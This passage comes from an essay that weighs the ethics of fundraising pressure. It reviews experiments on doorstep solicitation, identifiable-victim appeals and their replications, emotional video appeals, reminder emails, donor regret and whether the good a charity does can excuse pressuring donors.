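| The person refuses | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| A student with a survey at the front door | $6.20 |
| A solicitor for a well-liked local hospital at the front door | $3.75 |
| A solicitor for an unfamiliar charity at the front door | $1.44 |
| A bell ringer who says "please give today" outside a supermarket | About $0.04 |

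The first three figures come from the Chicago model. Andreoni and colleagues calculated the last from the 70 feet that shoppers had to walk to avoid the ringer, average walking speed and local wages. They also assumed that the cost was spread evenly between zero and eight cents among the people who didn't avoid her. The methods differ too much to conclude that a doorstep request is a hundred times as unpleasant as one outside a shop. Still, the difference in method probably doesn't explain the entire gap. Unlike a shopper, who can keep walking, a person at her own front door has to end a conversation with a solicitor who knows where she lives.

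The survey figure suggests that much of the pressure is unrelated to charity. The students at the door made no appeal for sick children, and many offered no payment, yet people disliked refusing them at least as much as they disliked refusing the hospital. Refusing a stranger who asks politely for help is unpleasant in itself, and a request from a friend or colleague adds peer pressure.

People also found it harder to refuse the hospital than the charity they hadn't heard of, though the solicitors used much the same approach for both. So part of the discomfort of refusing must depend on the charity. Someone who feels bad about turning away a children's hospital may be responding to a good reason to give, and it would be odd to hold that against the hospital. The refusal test should count the discomfort caused by the way a charity asks, not what people would feel from thinking about the cause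 alone.

The Chicago tick-box is an imperfect check because people used it the day before the solicitor came, without hearing the appeal. Some of the lost gifts may have come from people whom the appeal itself would have persuaded. The sealed envelope would be a better check because everyone would hear the whole appeal. If most donors still gave, we could be fairly confident that the request passed.

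Appeals by post already come close to this, at least when they contain no gift. DellaVigna and colleagues expect their results to apply to other high-pressure methods, such as phone drives and charity auctions, but much less to letters. Karlan and List's reply card used the Boston bell ringer's words, "please give today", but around 98% of recipients gave nothing, and they could refuse without facing anyone.

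## Emotion: whether an appeal to feeling bypasses judgement

A charity can mail people a letter with a photograph of a hungry child. The letter may pass the truth, awareness and refusal tests, because the child exists, any reader can see what the photograph is for, and nobody will know if the reader throws the letter away. It could still fail the reasons test if the photograph makes the reader give without weighing anything relevant. Much of the research on this question compares appeals about one identified person with statistics about many.

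### One girl or three million children

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports four experiments at a university in Pennsylvania. In the first, 121 people filled in a survey about technology for $5, paid in one-dollar bills. With the money they received a letter about Save the Children and an envelope, in which they could seal and return any amount as a donation. Some letters gave statistics about hunger in Africa, such as that food shortages in Malawi affected more than three million children. Others had a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger, and said that any donation would go to her. People who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.83, and those who read the statistics gave an average of $1.17.

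Before the letter, half the participants read a short lesson explaining that people typically react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. Its example was "Baby Jessica", who had fallen into a well in Texas and for whom the public sent over $700,000. Giving was more consistent after the lesson, but only because gifts for Rokia fell to $1.36, while gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed.

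Some readers might have taken "more strongly" to mean "too strongly" and cut their gifts to please the researchers. So in the second experiment, half of the 99 participants read that people react *less* strongly to statistics. The wording made no significant difference, and average gifts were between $1.00 and $1.43 in every group. In the third experiment, some people saw the statistics alongside Rokia's story. In the fourth, people first did arithmetic problems or answered questions about their feelings, such as what they felt on hearing the word "baby".

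| What else people saw or did | Average gift for Rokia | Average gift after statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first experiment) | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| The lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Nothing (third experiment) | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| The statistics as well as Rokia's story | $1.43 | – |
| Arithmetic problems | $1.19 | $1.54 |
| Questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |

Small and colleagues conclude that careful thought seems to weaken sympathy for one person without creating sympathy for larger groups. Their evidence about feelings is weaker than their evidence about gifts. In the first experiment, people who read about Rokia didn't report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. Feelings predicted gifts best among those who read about her without the lesson, but with around 30 people in each group, that could easily be chance.

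People may also have given more to Rokia because $5 could make a difference to one girl but would do little in a famine. That would be a reason for giving, good or bad. The fourth experiment was meant to exclude this explanation, since doing arithmetic doesn't change what $5 can achieve.

### How much of the effect survives

Reading about one child rather than statistics probably has very little effect on how much people give. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Maier and colleagues' replication of the original study as a failure. In the replication's much larger sample, this difference in what people read explained at most 0.3% of the variation in giving, with a best estimate of zero, compared with about 6% in the original study's first experiment.

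Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, or about a quarter of one percent of the variation in helping. The effect was reliable mainly for a single victim, or when the appeal had features such as a photograph of a child in poverty who bore little responsibility for her situation. Rokia fits this description almost exactly, so the choice of victim is unlikely to explain the failed replication. When Maier and colleagues reanalyzed these studies and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the correlation fell to 0.002.

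In *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023) had 3,671 people divide money between themselves and real children in need. In one of the two experiments, some participants saw the child's name, age, gender, nationality and photograph, while others learned nothing about the child. When people knew what their choice would do for the child, identified children received no more than unidentified children.

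The other experiment tested a subtler form of identification. Vu and colleagues varied whether a child had already been chosen and found no difference in giving. By contrast, Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, had reported that people gave more to house a needy family when they read that the charity "has" selected the family than when they read that it "will" select one. Neither group learned anything about the family, so this result would be an ideal example of a gift that depends on something irrelevant if it were reliable.

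Reviewers still disagree about whether charities should emphasize individual beneficiaries. *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?*, a review covering 1,339 studies, lists this among the best-supported ways to raise donations. But *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) reports that an audit led by René Bekkers at VU Amsterdam found that the effect had failed in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before the results are known. Bekkers's team warns that summaries of published studies tend to overstate effects, and *What Works* is a summary of such summaries. I trust the replications more, so I expect a charity that replaces its statistics with one child's story to raise little extra money on average.

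These results remove much of the standard evidence that sympathy distorts giving. They don't show that feelings have no influence, because a letter about three million hungry children can be upsetting too. Charities can also arouse far stronger feelings than a photograph and a few sentences are likely to.

### Vividness and need

The argument that emotional appeals are manipulative starts from the premise that a gift should depend on how badly people need help and how much good the money would do. Sympathy often seems to depend on other things. Small and colleagues mention that the public quickly raised £275,000 for a wounded Iraqi boy, Ali Abbas, and more than $48,000 to save a dog stranded on a ship near Hawaii. Small (2010) cites research in which one victim with a name and face caused more distress than a group of identified victims. That finding has also failed to replicate, but distress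 would still be a poor guide to need if people felt as much of it for one child as for eight. If a charity tests twenty photographs and keeps the one that raises the most money, some donors will give because of a girl's expression, though none of them would offer that as a reason.

The opposing view is that sympathy helps people appreciate reasons they would otherwise miss. Someone can read that three million children are short of food, and remember the number, without thinking about what it is like for a child to be hungry. Rokia's story prompts the reader to think about it. On this view, the person who reads the statistics is the one judging badly, and the smaller gifts in the table are not evidence of clear thinking. Small and colleagues say there is no correct amount to give, and that the bias they describe is only an inconsistency.

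The letter that combined Rokia's story with the statistics is awkward for critics of emotional appeals. Rokia's need was the same whether or not readers knew about millions of other children. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* makes the general point that knowing about people we can't help shouldn't make us less willing to help those we can. If the drop in gifts was real, the statistics seem to have distorted people's decisions more than the photograph did. A critic could reply that readers had realized other children might need the money more, but those who gave less kept the difference for themselves.

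Donors also respond little to facts alone. *Meta-analyses on charitable giving clarify evidence for empathic and effective altruism* (Hornsey, Spence and Chapman, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.42 between giving and how effective people think their gift will be. In experiments that changed how effective the gift appeared, the correlation was only 0.03, though the results varied a lot. Perhaps people who like a charity both give to it and assume it works. A letter containing only relevant facts may easily pass the reasons test but raise very little money.

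*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* found that among effective altruists, who try to give where it will do the most good, people with greater empathic ability gave more to effective charities. This offers some support for the more favorable view of feeling and counts against the assumption that more caring people reason less. But the finding is a correlation between people, so it doesn't show how a sad photograph affects someone's judgment in the moment.

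Feelings can also make people less generous than they would be on reflection. Small and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants decided which AIDS patients deserved subsidized treatment. When a second task distracted them, both liberals and conservatives gave less help to patients they blamed for their infection. Without the distraction, liberals helped those patients as much as other patients, so careful thought seems to have overcome their unsympathetic first reaction.

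It seems wrong, then, to call a request manipulative merely because it works through emotion. We should ask whether the person it moves would still respond to relevant facts. A researcher could send people the same photograph and vary how much good a donation actually does, perhaps by raising money for treatments that differ in price. If people gave no more when their money did ten times as much good, the feeling might be crowding out their judgment. The researcher would also need a comparison group that saw no photograph, since Hornsey's results suggest that people might ignore the difference even without one.

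### A typical child and an exceptional one

Suppose a charity treats malnourished children for $50 each. Most arrive thin and listless, eat fortified peanut paste for several weeks, and recover. One fundraising letter tells the true story of Amina, who recovered this way. Another tells the true story of Joseph, whose mother carried him for three days to reach the clinic. He was unconscious when they arrived, and he is now the best student in his school.

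Arousing emotion does not seem to be enough to bypass judgment. Both letters arouse emotion, but the pity a donor feels for Amina would also be appropriate for almost any child the donor's $50 might treat. If the charity replaced Amina with the next child on its list, the donor would have the same reason to give.

Joseph's letter arouses sympathy for a rescue that the donor's money is unlikely to bring about, since few of the children are so close to death. The charity could add a sentence saying how unusual he is. If gifts then fell to the level Amina's letter brings in, the extra money had probably come from readers who thought he was typical, and the original letter would fail the truth test. If gifts stayed high, readers may have already understood that he was exceptional, or they may have been too moved to care. Only the second is a problem under the reasons test. The charity could tell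 the two apart by asking readers what they expect $50 to do and testing whether they give a different amount when that expectation changes.

Baby Jessica's donors may have made a different kind of mistake. They knew whom they wanted to help, and nobody had told them she was typical. But her needs didn't grow as the money came in. Someone who sent $20 after the first half-million dollars had good reason to care about Jessica but little reason to think she needed another $20. We can notice a need through sympathy and still not know how large it is. A charity can tell donors how much it needs and when it has enough.

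(The letter about Rokia has another weakness. It promised that any money would go to her, but the researchers gave the donations to Save the Children. If the charity spent them on its general work, the promise was false, however typical she was.)

### Choosing whether to be moved

A donor who approves of an emotional appeal after it has worked may approve only because it worked. Better evidence would be whether, before the appeal, she wanted to be moved. Figueroa, Mol and colleagues (2025), in *Giving as a Self-Control Problem*, found a way to observe this. In January 2024 they recruited 1,400 people in the UK through Prolific, a website for paid research. Participants spent two minutes counting arrows to earn a 20% chance of winning £5. They then chose whether, if they won, they would keep all of it or keep £1 and give £4 to Save the Children, a gift the researchers would double to £8.

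Participants already knew about the donation decision. Before making it, they all had to read short descriptions of two videos and choose one to watch for two minutes. One video was always about how grass grows. For a third of the participants in the main comparison, the other was about ocean waves. For another third, it showed the charity's director of fundraising asking for a donation. For the rest, it was a promotional film about a nine-year-old girl whose city becomes a war zone. The film contained no information about the charity's work.

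The computer randomly showed people the video they preferred 60% of the time and the other one the rest of the time, so the researchers could compare people who had wanted the same video but seen different ones. The war film raised the share who gave by 18 percentage points and the director's request raised it by 10, though the difference between these effects could be chance. People also avoided the war film most. When the alternative was the grass, 58% preferred the grass to the war film, 46% to the director and 42% to the waves.

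Nobody was watching these people decide, so they weren't avoiding an awkward refusal in person. In a separate test, people expected the war film to make them feel more sadness, fear and compassion than the director's video, but about as much guilt. This supports the idea that people sometimes avoid an appeal because of how it will make them feel, which Andreoni and colleagues suspected was why some shoppers avoided the bell ringer.

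Among people offered the war film, the shares who gave were roughly as follows:

| | Saw the grass video | Saw the war film |
|---|---|---|
| Had chosen the grass video | 24% | 39% |
| Had chosen the war film | 36% | 59% |

To interpret these choices, the researchers assume that the value a person puts on an action has two parts:

*V*(*x* | *θ*) = *U*(*x*) + *E*(*x* | *θ*)

Here *x* is giving or keeping the money, and *θ* is the emotional state that a video produces. *U* is her considered view of each action, which the videos don't change, and *E* is how appealing each action feels in that state. If *U* matters much more to her than *E*, she does the same thing after either video. If *E* matters enough, she gives after the war film and keeps the money after the grass video. In the second case, whoever picks the video can control what she does.

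The researchers estimate that 26% of people had preferences that depended on the video in this way. About 60% of them chose the war film, which is consistent with wanting to give but needing a push. The other 40% would rather keep the money and would give only if they saw the film. About two-thirds of the participants whose decision didn't depend on the video would keep the money either way.

None of the giving experiments comes closer than this one to observing people consent to an emotional influence before it happens. Suppose a woman thinks she ought to give but knows that she will probably think about the £5 when the moment comes, so she chooses the war film to make sure she gives. She is using the film to act on her judgment, not to bypass it, much as someone might ask a friend to make her go to the gym.

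However, far fewer people gave informed consent than the 60% suggests. The main model classes about 59% of participants as naive, meaning they didn't foresee how the video would affect them, and assumes that they picked a video at random. Their choices therefore don't show which of them wanted to give, so the model assumes that they resemble the people who did foresee the effect. About 6% of participants knowingly chose the film to make themselves give, and about 4% knowingly avoided it to stop themselves. Under a looser definition of foresight, the figures are about 8% and 5%. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the first group is larger.

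Another reason for caution is that most people who chose the war film said they did so because they were curious or interested. They had agreed to watch a sad film before deciding about a donation, which is more than most charities ask, but that isn't quite the same as wanting the film to change their decision.

About 15 of every 100 people who had chosen the grass video but were shown the war film gave money because of the switch. They had read a description of the film and tried to make their decision without seeing it. A charity does much the same as the experiment when it plays an upsetting film to people who can't easily avoid it. I think these donors have a reasonable complaint even if the film was accurate and the cause was good.

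How serious the complaint is depends on why people declined the film. Among those who preferred the grass video, 65% mentioned avoiding emotions, but most answers were too vague to show whether people were protecting their money or just didn't want two minutes of distress. Someone who only wanted to avoid distress never decided against giving, and may be glad afterwards that she gave. People can also avoid an appeal to keep from thinking about a reason they know is good. In Vu's experiments, participants who had to click a button to find out how their choice would affect a child they knew nothing about gave less than those who were told automatically. A person who would rather not know that a child needs help can hardly complain that a charity told her. But the war film contained no information about what people's £4 would do, and the charity could have given that information to those who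 declined the film.

### Guilt and the reaction against it

Unlike compassion, which is about the child, guilt is about ourselves. Noggle's idea is that emotions should suit the situation, so a letter gives a reader a faulty emotion if it makes her feel guilty when she has neither caused a famine nor failed in any duty to relieve it. If she has ignored a duty to give, guilt may be the right response. People disagree about how much we owe to strangers, so they will also disagree about which guilt appeals pass the reasons test.

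Charities often appeal to guilt, but this can put people off. Seyb (2015), in *Emotional Appeals*, describes two older studies in which advertisements meant to make people feel guilty also made them feel anger and contempt. The usual explanation is reactance, the urge to resist when we think someone is trying to limit our freedom. People regard giving as voluntary, so they may turn against a charity that seems to manipulate their feelings to get money.

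Seyb tested this with 80 students in New Zealand, using a copy of a real charity's website with four versions of the donation button. One added "You should help" to induce guilt. Two others added "You can help" and "People like generous people", and the fourth had no added message. She expected the guilt button to reduce donations and trust in the charity, but the results didn't support this or any of her other predictions. With about 20 students per button, she could have detected only a very large effect, and the three-word guilt message was mild.

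The button in Vu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that some people give to avoid feeling bad about themselves, which the paper calls "giving in". If all the donors had cared only about the child, they should have clicked it to find out how to help and then given just as much. Vu and colleagues expected giving in to be more common when people knew who the child was, but found no clear sign of this. So a child's photograph doesn't seem to make people more likely to give out of guilt than a description of an anonymous child does.

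If donors resent a guilt appeal when they recognize it, the appeal will work best on people who don't recognize it, and it may also fail the awareness test. But resentment alone doesn't prove that the charity did something wrong. Some donors may resent an attempt to manipulate them, while others may resent being reminded of a duty they would rather forget. To tell these apart, a researcher could compare a letter containing unfair blame with one containing a true statement of how little a gift would cost the reader, after checking that both cause similar guilt. If readers resented only the first letter, they would seem to be objecting to the unfair blame.

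## Regret, satisfaction and later trust

A donor can resent a guilt appeal while reading it and still be glad a month later that she gave. The regret test concerns her later, informed judgment of both the gift and how the charity obtained it, and she may judge the two differently. For example, a man may be pleased that a children's hospital has his $10 but still think the solicitor should not have kept him from his dinner.

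### Signs of regret

Researchers have mostly inferred regret from what donors do after giving. Each of the usual measures misses some people who have a complaint:

| Measure | What a bad result suggests | Who can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Stated satisfaction | Donors are unhappy with their decision | Donors who don't know how the charity influenced them |
| Refund requests | Donors want this gift back | Donors whose gift was too small to be worth reclaiming |
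| Cancellations | Regular donors no longer want to pay | One-time donors, who have nothing to cancel |
| Unsubscribing | People don't want more requests | People who delete the emails unread |
| Later gifts | Donors trust the charity less | Donors who give again under the same pressure |

The measures also count people with no complaint, such as a donor who cancels because she has lost her job. Each measure is more useful for some requests than others. Refunds were informative about the pre-ticked weekly boxes because some donors were paying for gifts they hadn't meant to make. But someone who knowingly gave $5 to end a conversation is unlikely to ask for it back, even if he regrets opening the door.

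Hardly any giving experiments ask donors directly about regret. One exception is *Searching to avoid regret in charitable giving* (Jhunjhunwala, 2023), in which 484 Ohio State University students decided how to split $80 between themselves and one of four charities working in Africa. One student in 40 would win the money. The students could first read about the charities, which were given false names. Half knew that if they gave, they would then see how the four charities ranked.

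Students who saw the rankings and hadn't picked the top charity were then asked whether they wished they had done better. Among those who had given to the worst one, 42% chose the strongest answer, "Yes, I really wish I had done more", compared with 33% for the third-ranked charity and about one in eight for the second. When the students repeated the exercise with four new charities, 43% of the group that saw rankings read about all four beforehand, compared with about 10% of the others. They didn't give less than before.

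Jhunjhunwala argues that donors usually do so little research partly because they never find out how their choice compares with the alternatives, so they have no regret to avoid. Unlike someone who picks a bad restaurant, a donor who picks a bad charity may never find out. If this is right, a charity shouldn't be very reassured that few of its donors express regret. The students' regret was also about where their money went. Nobody had pressed them to give, so the experiment can't show how people feel about pressure.

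### Giving in front of someone else

In *Reluctant altruism and peer pressure in charitable giving*, Reyniers and Bhalla (2013) looked at pressure from another donor. They paid 211 students at the London School of Economics £10 each to fill in a survey, and invited them to give some of it to one of five charities. About half the students decided alone. The rest were in pairs and knew before deciding that their partner would find out what they gave. Paired students gave an average of £3.64, compared with £2.55 for those who decided alone. Most of the difference arose because fewer of the paired students gave nothing (28% against 41%).

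The partners then discussed their decisions for two minutes and could change them. Most students (78%) kept their original amounts, and nearly all of those who changed moved toward their partner's figure. Everyone then rated their agreement with the statement "I am happy with my donation decision" on a five-point scale. Students who gave more were happier, but at any given amount, paired students were a quarter of a point less happy than those who had decided alone. Reyniers and Bhalla think the pairs may have felt coerced. They argue that if a partner's gift had mainly been useful information about how much to give, it should have made people more comfortable with their decisions.

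But comparing people who gave the same amount can mislead. Suppose a keen student and a lukewarm one decide alone. The keen student gives £5 and rates her decision 5, while the lukewarm one gives nothing and rates hers 4. If they decided in pairs, both would give £5 and their ratings would stay the same. The average rating among people who gave £5 would be lower in pairs (4.5 instead of 5), although neither student would be less happy.

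Without the adjustment for amount, paired students were still slightly less happy (an implied average rating of about 4.1, compared with 4.3 for the others), but the difference could be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that people give more when someone else will know, but weak evidence that they mind. The students also gave their ratings within minutes, some just after talking to the person whose opinion they may have worried about. It would be better to ask them in private a week later.

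### Reminders and the people who leave

A charity can measure one kind of dissatisfaction by counting the people who unsubscribe. *The hidden costs of nudging* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2016) reports an experiment with DanChurchAid, one of Denmark's largest charities. In May 2013 the charity emailed 17,391 past donors to ask for money for poor children in Africa. Half of them, chosen at random, got a reminder a week later unless they had already given or unsubscribed. In the reminder group, 46 people gave, compared with 30 in the other group, a difference that could be chance. The effect on the mailing list was much clearer: 318 people in the reminder group unsubscribed, compared with 186 in the other group, or about eight extra unsubscribers for every extra donor.

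These departures cost the charity money only if the people who left would have given again. Damgaard and Gravert estimate that unsubscribing reduced people's donations by 0.62 kroner (about 11 cents) a month, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true loss could be zero. Gravert writes in Behavioral Scientist's *The Hidden Costs of Reminders* that the reminder reduced the appeal's total gains over a donor's lifetime by a third. The loss depends heavily on how much the charity discounts future donations. For a regular email that raised 1.38 kroner per recipient, the working paper estimates later losses of 0.38 kroner at a discount rate of 10% a year and 1.13 kroner at 2%.

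In July 2015, the economists tested whether people unsubscribe because they expect more emails. DanChurchAid emailed more than 43,000 past donors, with a postscript saying that it normally contacted them once a month. For one group, the postscript added that they would get only one email in the next three months. For another, it added that a sponsor would donate a meal to a child for every subscriber who gave in response to the next email. With the ordinary postscript, 0.49% of people unsubscribed within three days. The promise of fewer emails reduced this to 0.30% and the promise of meals to 0.36%, though the second reduction may be due to chance. The number of donors was almost the same in all three groups.

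These promises may only have delayed people's decisions to leave. A month later the charity emailed everyone who was still on the list:

| What the July postscript promised | Unsubscribed in July | Unsubscribed in August | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 71 | 70 | 141 |
| Fewer emails | 44 | 90 | 134 |
| Meals for children | 52 | 97 | 149 |

People who unsubscribed also had to choose a reason. The most common was that they no longer wanted to give to DanChurchAid, though this may be partly because it came first in the list. More people objected to being asked directly for money than to the number of emails, and some wrote that they would decide for themselves when to give. In Jensby (2017), *Reminder emails increase the number of donations, but…*, Damgaard says that asking people to donate exposes them to "a form of pressure and feelings of guilt". But unsubscribing is better evidence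 that people want to avoid the next request than that they regret an earlier gift. Everyone on the list had given before, and many of those who left may have been happy that they gave.

### Putting a price on annoyance

Damgaard and Gravert also estimated what the emails cost the people who received them. They assume that a subscriber's inclination to give, *a*, rises and falls from month to month. If she receives an email and gives *g* kroner, her net gain that month is

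*a* × ln(1 + *g*) − *g* − *Λ*

The first term is her satisfaction from giving, the second is the money she gives up, and *Λ* is the annoyance of receiving the email. If she gives nothing, she loses only *Λ*. In the model, she never remembers to give without an email. Unsubscribing spares her future annoyance, but she also misses chances to give that she would have welcomed, so she unsubscribes when she expects the annoyance to outweigh what she would miss.

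The economists first used past donations to estimate how *a* varies. They then looked for the value of *Λ* that would make subscribers who plan a year ahead unsubscribe as often as the real ones did, and arrived at 12.95 kroner, or $2.35. This is between the Chicago estimates of what it costs people to refuse the two charities at the door, which seems high for an email. The working paper uses it to calculate the effect of a regular monthly email on the people who receive it:

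| | Share of recipients | Gain or loss per person |
|---|---|---|
| Give that month | 1.53% | +723 kroner |
| Don't give | 98.47% | −12.95 kroner |
| Average | | −1.69 kroner |

On these figures, recipients lose more than the charity gains, which is about one krone per person if it discounts future donations by 10% a year. (This leaves out the good that the charity does with the money.)

The gain of 723 kroner is hard to believe. According to the formula, someone who chooses to give 200 kroner has an *a* of 201, so before we subtract her annoyance, she gains about 866 kroner from the gift. If giving is this rewarding, it would take a lot of annoyance to make anyone leave the list, so a model that overstates the satisfaction also overstates the annoyance. The model also assumes that every email annoys everyone equally. It seems at least as likely that a few people hate the emails and the rest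 delete them without much thought. In that case, applying the same annoyance to all the non-donors would greatly exaggerate the total annoyance.

The 1.53% share who give is also questionable, because it is the average for a month and includes gifts at Christmas and after disasters. Only 0.65% gave in response to the July email with the ordinary postscript. Using 0.65% instead, with the other figures unchanged, would raise the average loss to about 8 kroner.

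Damgaard and Gravert (2018) conclude in the published paper that ignoring the hidden costs of reminders overstates the benefit to donors tenfold, and that the charity itself may lose from sending them. This wording suggests that donors still gain a little, whereas the working paper estimated a loss. Reminders fairly clearly drive some people away, but we can't be confident that they leave the average recipient worse off.

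### Later gifts

Most people who dislike a request stay on the charity's list, but the request may affect how they respond to the next one. Every semester, the University of Zurich asks students whether they want to give 7 francs to a loan fund for students in financial difficulty and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. For one semester, Meier offered 600 randomly chosen students a match of 3 or 6 francs if they gave to both. The match increased giving while it lasted, but giving fell by more than that in later semesters, so over the whole period the offer reduced the share who gave.

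If the students had only given earlier than they otherwise would have, the later drop in gifts should have roughly matched the initial increase. Meier suggests several reasons why the drop was larger. The students may have felt controlled by the match and enjoyed giving less, or taken it as a sign of mistrust. They may also have started looking for other charities that offered a match, or concluded that the university needed an incentive because few people gave. Only the first two explanations involve objections to how the university asked. The comparison group was also slightly more generous to begin with, so the simple comparison may exaggerate the decline. Matches don't always reduce later giving, and the one that Karlan and colleagues studied increased giving only after its deadline.

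In the German study of regular donors, Grunewald and colleagues found that people who had ignored a one-time appeal were most reluctant to raise their monthly payments when the two letters came 30 to 60 days apart. This reluctance had largely disappeared after 90 days. Donors who had responded to the appeal remained more willing than others to raise their payments at every interval the researchers examined.

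The researchers explain these results with a stock of "virtue capital", meaning the satisfaction a person draws from her past good behavior. Next month's stock is

*A*ₜ₊₁ = *δA*ₜ + *d*ₜ

where *A*ₜ is this month's stock, *d*ₜ is this month's gift and *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction that survives from month to month. A larger stock makes giving more rewarding. Refusing an appeal reduces the stock, perhaps because the donor feels guilty or thinks less of herself.

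Irritation could explain part of the pattern just as well. Grunewald and colleagues reject donor fatigue as an explanation because they would expect it mainly among people who had responded to the appeal, and those people became more willing to give. But an unwanted letter probably irritates people who ignore it more than people who were glad to respond. We would also expect irritation to fade within a few months. Whether people felt guilt or irritation matters for the regret test, because a donor who feels guilty about saying no may wish she had given, while an irritated donor may wish the charity hadn't contacted her.

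These effects did not show up in cancellations. Donors who received a letter asking for a larger monthly payment were no more likely to cancel within two months than donors who didn't. The comparison is only descriptive, because the charity eventually wrote to everyone. Still, it suggests people can become less receptive to a charity long before they stop supporting it.

### Offering to stop asking

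A charity could let people choose whether to hear from it again. Späth (2021), in *It’s me again… Ask Avoidance and the Dynamics of Charitable Giving*, cites van Diepen and colleagues' observation that people became irritated when charities sent too many letters. He also cites an experiment by Kamdar and colleagues in which total donations rose when people could opt out of future requests. People may have given more out of gratitude for the offer, but some may have given to avoid being asked again.

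Späth tried to separate these motives in a laboratory in Göttingen, where 178 people received €10 and could give some of it to the Red Cross. People asked once gave an average of €1.26, and those asked three times gave €1.44. A third group, who could tick a box after the first request to avoid the other two, gave €1.96. A fourth group, in which only people who had given at least 10 cents could use the box, gave €1.36. Späth assumed that only the unconditional offer would make people grateful.

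The differences between these averages could all be due to chance. After adjusting for age, gender and attitudes, Späth found some evidence that the unconditional offer increased giving, but this result depended on which adjustments he made. Everyone decided alone in a curtained cubicle, so three requests may have created little pressure. The clearest result is that 31% of people took the unconditional offer, and those who declined it gave more than twice as much as those who took it (€2.38, compared with €1.01). A charity that offers people a way out can therefore learn who minds being asked, and may lose little by leaving them alone.

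If the charity keeps writing to people until they give, it is charging them to stop the letters. Someone who pays $20 for this may be satisfied and never complain, but she would have been better off if the charity had never written to her.

### When regret misleads

Regret can be a poor guide to whether a charity treated a donor badly. She may regret a gift because her car broke down the following week, or because the charity later had a scandal nobody could have foreseen, but neither shows that anything was wrong with the request. She may also become stingier. A man who gives £50 after hearing a refugee describe her escape may want the money back the next morning to buy a jacket. He has had time to reflect, but he may also have stopped thinking about the refugee, so his second decision isn't necessarily wiser.

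The same problem arises when people promise money and pay later. In 2021, James Andreoni and Marta Serra-Garcia reported evidence that people change their minds between pledging a gift and paying it. In 2023, Felix Kölle and Lukas Wenner reported a contrary result, so it is unclear how general such reversals are. Even a reliable reversal could have different explanations. If a charity records two broken pledges of $100, the donor who pledged at home may have given in to temptation when the bill arrived, while the one who pledged in front of her colleagues may have been correcting a decision she made under pressure.

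Donors who never discover that they were deceived may feel no regret. If a charity invents an orphan and sends cheerful updates about her every Christmas, her sponsors may be among its most satisfied and loyal supporters. That charity would do better on every measure in the first table than an honest one that reports disappointing results.

People also regret not giving, and none of those measures record that. On DanChurchAid's mailing list, almost all donations came on the day of an email or the day after. Some donors would presumably have been sorry to miss the chance, and other people who would have enjoyed giving may have been too busy to open the email. If a charity never asked anyone, it would have no regretful donors, but many people might wish they had helped.

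### What an informed donor would endorse

The regret test avoids some of these problems because it depends on what donors would think if they were informed, rather than on how they feel now. The sponsors of the invented orphan would presumably object once they learned the truth. A charity could run the test by writing to a random sample of donors a week after they gave, explaining how it had designed the request, and asking each donor whether to let the gift stand or take it back. The form should have no option preselected, and nobody should thank the donors or plead with them while they decide.

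Some people will take back money whenever someone offers it, so the charity would need to make the same offer to donors who had received a plain request. Suppose it sends each of two letters to 1,000 people:

| | Plain letter | Letter with a pressure technique |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | 50 | 80 |
| Take the gift back | 5 | 23 |
| Let the gift stand | 45 | 57 |

The technique brought in 30 more donors but also led 18 more people to take their money back, a net gain of 12 gifts that people did not take back after learning how the charity had obtained them. If donors to both letters were equally likely to take their money back, we would expect only 8 people to have done so after the second letter. That result would have given little sign that the technique produced gifts people later disowned.

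The charity could also invite those who had said no to reconsider. If many of them gave, the first request had probably failed to persuade some people who wanted to help. The invitation is another request, though, so it would have to be as easy to ignore as the refund offer.

The wording of the explanation would affect the results. More donors will ask for their money back if they are told "We used a psychological trick to get your money" than if they are told "we suggested an amount that many donors find helpful", though both might describe the same €20 in a box. The charity would also have to decide how much to say about its work. If donors learned both that it had used a misleading photograph and that its program was unusually effective, some might let the gift stand only because the program was effective. It would therefore help to ask donors separately whether they were glad the charity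 had the money and whether they accepted how it had asked.

A donor who objects to the request but doesn't ask for her money back still has a complaint, like the patient in Gorin's example who is grateful for the treatment his doctor steered him toward. She may let the gift stand out of generosity, which seems a poor reason to dismiss her objection. There is also no obvious number of objectors at which a request becomes unacceptable. If 57 of the 80 donors let their gifts stand, their approval doesn't resolve the complaint of the other 23.

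Approval is harder to interpret when it comes from people the charity has influenced for years. Someone who has read its letters since she was twenty may judge each new appeal by standards she learned from the earlier ones. Reading a page of accurate information about the latest letter won't show her what she would have thought of it without the others.

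## Whether the good done for recipients can excuse pressure

If donors object to how a charity asked them for money, the charity could accept the complaint and still reply that the money treated sick children, who needed it far more than the donors needed to be left undisturbed. This reply is most relevant to the interests test, which is about gains to the asker at the donor's expense.

Even after counting the satisfaction of giving as a gain to donors, DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that the doorstep visits for the children's hospital left households worse off by an average of $1.10. But the solicitors weren't collecting for themselves, and it would be odd to ignore what the patients gained. Someone who defends pressure could argue as follows:

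1. The request raises money that would not otherwise have gone to a good cause.
2. The charity does a lot of good with the money.
3. Each person asked loses little.
4. No gentler request would do as much good.
5. So the charity is justified in pressing people to give.

Giving experiments can't tell us how much good a charity does, but they can tell us roughly how much would be enough.

### The break-even point

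According to the model, the hospital's solicitors collected about 72 cents per household visited. They earned $9.50 an hour and reached about 20 households an hour, so wages took 47.5 cents per household and left the hospital with 24.4 cents. Households lost $1.10 per visit, including the money they gave. To make up for that loss, each dollar that reached the hospital had to do about $4.50 worth of good (1.10 ÷ 0.244). If a dollar bought care worth only a dollar to patients, each visit would leave people as a whole 86 cents worse off.

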